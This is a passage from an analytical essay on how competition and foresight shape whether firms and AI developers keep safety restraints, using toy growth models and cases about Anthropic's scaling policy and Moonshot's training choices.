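AI might make selection among firms stronger by making firms easier to copy. In a 2007 essay, *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that corporations copy themselves too poorly to evolve as organisms do. Companies compete and sometimes create new companies, but much of a company's character comes from its leaders, who can't be copied. If a company hardly resembles its great-great-grandparent, selection can accumulate improvements over only about four generations.

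Suppose one bakery makes 8 more loaves an hour than average, and each new bakery founded by staff from an earlier one keeps half of its parent's advantage. Over four generations, the advantage falls to 4, 2, 1 and then 0.5 loaves. If each new bakery keeps 95 per cent, the fourth generation still has an advantage of 6.5 loaves, so later improvements can add to the first one before it disappears.

In *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI workers would remove this limit. A company could copy its best engineer, or a whole team, with everything they know. A method that depended on one talented person could then spread intact to a hundred offices, including the parts nobody had managed to write down.

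Patel's argument is strongest for complicated know-how, which human firms copy badly. It matters less for simple policies, such as a bakery's rule about stale bread, which is easy to pass on to a second shop, whoever works there. Selection also acts through the growth of existing firms, which requires no copying. Yudkowsky's objection therefore counts against the idea that selection gradually builds complex organisations, but much less against the idea that it spreads a policy some firms already have.

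Copying staff would not copy the whole firm. In Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, a new agent's prompt contained everything that distinguished it from its competitors. A real company also has customers, debts and premises, so a copied team may do badly in a different location. If every bakery can rent the same AI workers, they no longer give any bakery an advantage. The Kenyan trial suggests that firms could still differ in how well their owners use AI workers.

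*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) calculates how fast a population adapts when its members can learn or search as well as compete. In the model, each individual chooses between two actions, and only one of them succeeds in each generation. The first action's success rate rises permanently from 40 to 60 per cent, after which the population grows fastest if 60 per cent of its members choose that action. At the start, one individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already chooses it at that rate, while the rest follow the old pattern. The table shows the average number of generations before the growth lost through poor adaptation falls to 1 per cent of its initial level.

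| What drives adaptation | Generations |
|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 |
| Selection and inherited learning | 22 |
| Selection, inherited learning and search | 6.2 |

With inherited learning, members of the poorly adapted lineage close 10 per cent of the remaining gap each generation and pass on the improvement. With search, they also try a new variant that closes up to half the gap.

Much of the first figure is the time a very rare lineage needs to become common. If half the population had been well adapted from the start, the same model would give about 40 generations for selection alone. Lo and Zhao also assume that learning always moves behaviour in the right direction. With these values, learning beats selection in the long run only if it closes more than about 8 per cent of the gap per generation.

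As with the two bakeries, learning by the laggard speeds up adaptation but weakens selection. Selection becomes important again if the learners have the wrong target. If they aim for 55 per cent instead of 60, more search brings them to 55 sooner, but only selection can correct the remaining error. It does so very slowly, because the well-adapted lineage's growth advantage over them is about a sixteenth of its advantage over the old behaviour. Lo and Zhao are modelling lineages of AI systems, but principals could make a similar mistake if they all pursued a slightly wrong measure of success.

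### Switching before anyone fails

Principals can also copy one another, and whether restraint survives depends on what they copy. Suppose that some principals are restrained, meaning that they refuse certain profitable uses of AI, and that unrestrained principals grow 10 per cent faster per period. If half of this advantage comes from a better way of organising work, restrained principals can copy the method and keep their limits, which reduces the gap to 5 per cent. Starting from equal shares, unrestrained principals would then have 62 per cent of the industry after ten periods instead of 72 per cent, so learning from competitors would have weakened selection against restraint.

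Restrained principals can also give up their limits. The next table compares this with selection, starting again from equal shares. In the first column of results, unrestrained principals grow 10 per cent faster and nobody changes policy. In the second, everyone grows at the same rate, but a fifth of the remaining restrained principals drop their limits in each period. The third combines the two.

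| Periods | Unrestrained share, selection only | Unrestrained share, switching only | Unrestrained share, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| 5 | 62% | 84% | 88% |
| 10 | 72% | 95% | 98% |

With selection alone, unrestrained principals grow by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or 2.59, relative to restrained ones over ten periods, so the restrained share falls from half to 1/3.59, or about 28 per cent. With switching alone, the restrained share falls to 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 5 per cent. Selection alone would take 31 periods to bring it that low.

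Nobody has to fail or even shrink in the switching case. In the Price equation, the selection term is zero and all the change occurs within the principals. Selection would also have little further effect if it started now. With 95 per cent of the industry unrestrained, a 10 per cent growth advantage would raise that share by only about half a percentage point in the next period, compared with nearly two points at 72 per cent.

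Foresight can therefore bring about the outcome that selection favours, and do so sooner. The prospect of selection still matters, because principals give up restraint when they expect to lose customers or influence by keeping it. That expectation may be wrong. In the switching column, restrained principals grow as fast as everyone else, so those who switch gain nothing. If nearly everyone switches early, few restrained principals remain to show that restraint did not slow growth.

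The speed of the change depends on the example's invented rates. If only about 6 per cent of restrained principals switched per period, switching and selection would produce the same share after ten periods. At lower switching rates, selection would be faster. The example shows that principals who foresee competitive pressure don't necessarily escape its result, but the actual rate of switching would have to be measured.

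### When foresight supports restraint

Unrestrained principals can also adopt limits. Suppose that they keep their 10 per cent growth advantage but some of them switch after each period's growth. If about 4.5 per cent switch each period, the two groups stay equal in size. If more than 9.1 per cent do, unrestrained conduct eventually disappears, even though it always grows faster.

Principals have a selfish reason to reform if harmful conduct is likely to ruin them. If a scandal or lawsuit closes one unrestrained principal in eleven each period, this cancels their 10% advantage, since 1.1 × 10/11 = 1. If the risk is higher, selection favours restraint, and principals who see this can change before they fail as Pan Am did. Lawmakers can create such a risk deliberately, and so can customers who learn how a firm uses its AI.

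Restraint is harder to sustain when the damage falls on everyone. Suppose five AI companies can each gain £10 million by dropping a safeguard. Each dropped safeguard costs every company an expected £6 million, because an accident would harm the whole industry. If all five drop their safeguards, each gains £10 million and loses £30 million. But a company that restores its safeguard alone gives up £10 million to save itself only £6 million. Selection can't solve this problem, because the shared losses don't make a careful company grow faster than a careless one.

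All five companies would be £20 million better off if they kept their safeguards, so far-sighted principals have good reason to seek an agreement. They also have reason to break it, because a company that drops its safeguard while the others keep theirs gains £4 million. Foresight can support restraint here only if principals can bind their competitors as well as themselves. An agreement would have to let the companies check one another's conduct, impose a penalty of more than £4 million for breaking it, and cover new companies, which could otherwise take the gain instead.

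### Anthropic and Moonshot

In its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it removed its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic argued in version 3.0 of the policy that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that had paused would be less able to do safety research. It also argued that governments had been slow to act and that a company could not meet some of the strictest requirements alone.

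These reasons closely resemble those of a restrained principal who switches. Anthropic had not failed, and it justified the change by what would happen if it held back while its competitors did not. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which makes sense if much of the risk is shared.

A company that simply wanted more freedom could give the same reasons Anthropic gave. Anthropic's belief about the effects of a pause could also be sincere but mistaken. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organisers cited the February decision among their reasons. The dispute is partly about whether Anthropic was responding to competitive pressure or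 adding to it, though a company in a race can do both.

In the same year, the Chinese AI company Moonshot accepted a lower score on a test by which customers and rivals could judge its model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to reduce misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent.

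The limit may not have hurt Moonshot much. The previous model had scored only 33 per cent on the same test, so customers still got a large improvement. In November, Moonshot also published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Sebastian Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that in early December the model ranked first among models with public weights on a broad index of performance. A developer can't recall published weights, so it has a strong reason to remove dangerous abilities before release. Moonshot may have expected the change to reassure governments and customers, in which case competitive pressure could have favoured restraint.

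These two cases can't show whether foresight generally weakens or supports restraint. One company withdrew a promise about what it would do in future, while the other changed the training of a single product, and the costs of the two decisions may have been very different. Nobody can observe how Anthropic would have fared if it had kept its commitment, or how many customers Moonshot would have won with the higher score. Both decisions are also recent, and they became news because they were striking, so the comparison leaves out companies that quietly kept or dropped a safeguard.

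A better study would follow many AI developers, and the firms that use their systems, for several years. It would record each company's safety policies, its growth, and the reasons it gave before it knew the results. If selection explains a decline in restraint across the industry, restrained companies should keep their policies and lose market share. If foresight explains it, companies should loosen their policies before market shares change much. Researchers should also check whether companies that kept their limits grew more slowly, because an industry can abandon restraint for fear of losing business even when restraint would not have hurt growth.
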